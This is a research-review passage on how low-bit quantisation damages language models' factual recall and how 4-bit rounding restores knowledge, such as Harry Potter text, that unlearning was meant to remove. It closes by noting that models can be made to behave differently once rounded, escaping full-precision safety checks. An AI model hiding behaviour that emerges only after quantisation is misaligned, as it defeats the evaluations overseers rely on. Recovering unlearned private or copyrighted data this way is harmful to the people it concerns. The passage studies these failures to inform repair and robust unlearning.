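To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers copied activity from the 16-bit model into the rounded models and checked whether the right answer came back. In the 4-bit model, it often did when they replaced the activity on the last token of the subject's name in an early layer, so the later layers could still use the information but were receiving too weak a signal. In the 2-bit model, the same replacement had no effect. More than 30% of the gates that switch neurons on or off had flipped, and only about a tenth of the most active neurons were the same as in the original.

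Rounding only a few early layers to 2 bits can sharply reduce a model's factual accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the first layer of the Llama model to 2 bits and left the other 31 at 16 bits, accuracy on facts that survive 4-bit rounding fell from 100% to 65%. It fell to 42% when they rounded the first two layers and to 2.5% when they rounded the first six.

The 4-bit damage was easier to repair. Keeping the Llama model's first two layers at 8 bits brought back 68% of the lost facts, and strengthening the signal in one later layer raised this to 75%. These figures count only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, so they can't show whether the repair broke any that it got right.

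Hu and Ramachandran found that the damage from 4-bit precision is mostly spread across the network. They raised each layer to 8 bits on its own to measure how much of the lost score it recovered, then restored layers cumulatively, starting with those that helped most. On average, recovering three quarters of the loss took 49% of the layers. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where restoring three of the 36 layers recovered essentially all of the loss.

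None of the low-compute methods the researchers tried could reliably locate the damage. Tasks whose attention patterns changed more after rounding lost more accuracy, but this link disappeared after controlling for the model and the type of task. Protecting the layers that seemed to do most of the computing recovered 13% or less in six of nine models. The size of the rounding errors didn't reliably show where the damage was either. In Qwen3-8B, the three crucial layers accounted for only about 7% of the total error in the weights.

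The two studies agree that early layers matter most in Llama models, but they disagree about Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Zhou and colleagues found that damage built up evenly through Qwen3-8B and that Mistral-7B was most vulnerable in its first layers. Hu and Ramachandran found that three layers were crucial in Qwen3-8B and that restoring Mistral-7B's last layer helped it most. The studies used different tasks, rounding methods and Mistral versions, any of which could explain the disagreement. It seems researchers can't tell from a model's architecture alone where rounding will hurt it.

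Rounding a model's activations as well as its weights may cause damage in different places. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) traces most of the damage from rounding activations to a few dozen attention heads. Perplexity can mislead people trying to repair a model. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) describes corrections for 3-bit models in several languages. Correcting only half of the layers gave better perplexity but a worse score on a test of general knowledge.

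### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as the text of a copyrighted book or someone's private details, without retraining it from scratch. Most methods train the model a little more, so that it gets worse at the text it should forget but stays good at other text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that kept the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at 16 bits and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The scores below, out of 100, come from a test on the *Harry Potter* novels and measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matched the book.

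| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned by negative preference optimisation | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimisation treats that text as an example of a bad answer. In both rows, the researchers also trained the model to keep its original predictions on other text. At 16 bits, both models looked as if they had never been trained on the novels, but at 4 bits they reproduced much of the text. GPTQ and AWQ, another standard rounding method, gave almost the same results on news articles.

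The recovery percentages depend on whether the original model is also rounded. Zhang and colleagues report that the gradient ascent model recovers to 89%, which fits their table only if the original is rounded to 4 bits too (75.6 out of 85.3). Compared with the unrounded original, the figure is 76%. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54% on news articles. This matches Zhang and colleagues' scores for verbatim text when measured against the unrounded original, so the two papers are consistent.

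Zhang and colleagues argue that the knowledge returns because unlearning changes the weights so little. To keep the model useful, researchers make small adjustments, often 10 or more times smaller than in ordinary training. Suppose unlearning changes the first section's example weight from 0.0372 to 0.0366. Both values round to 0.0429 on the 4-bit grid, so the change disappears. On the 8-bit grid they round to 47 and 46 steps, so the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

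This is probably not the whole explanation. The 8-bit grid is about 18 times finer, so if fewer than 0.1% of the weights change value at 4 bits, roughly 2% at most would change at 8 bits. Yet the forgetting survives at 8 bits. Wang and colleagues also report that an unlearned model forgets only within a narrow range of weights. In their plots, the loss on the forgotten text changes sharply around the unlearned model, while the loss on other text is much flatter. Under the approximation used in Optimal Brain Damage, the effect of curvature grows with the square of the error. Rounding errors are about 18 times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so this effect is more than 300 times as large and could easily push the model out of that range.

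Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better but can harm the model. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes only to the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted text. For one method, this lowered the *Harry Potter* score at 4 bits from 17.9 to 0, but the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before rounding. Wang and colleagues imitated rounding during unlearning and updated only a few layers. On news articles, their method reduced one 4-bit score for verbatim text from 33.8 to 22.2, close to the 20.8 of a model trained without the articles. It also preserved more of the model's other knowledge than Zhang and colleagues' method, scoring 38.9 compared with 32.5.

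Other methods from 2026 have had partial success. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in a small set of added weights, so that the changes are large enough to survive 4-bit rounding. With the methods in *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), forgetting mostly holds at 4 bits, although KUDA's models lose some general usefulness. Khan and Sohel compared seven methods in *DurableUn* (2026) and found none that combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit rounding.

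In these unlearned models, the low bits help determine whether the model can recite a book, so finding out what a rounded model remembers requires testing the rounded copy. Someone can also make a model behave differently after rounding, so a safety check of the full-precision version may not hold for the version that people use.
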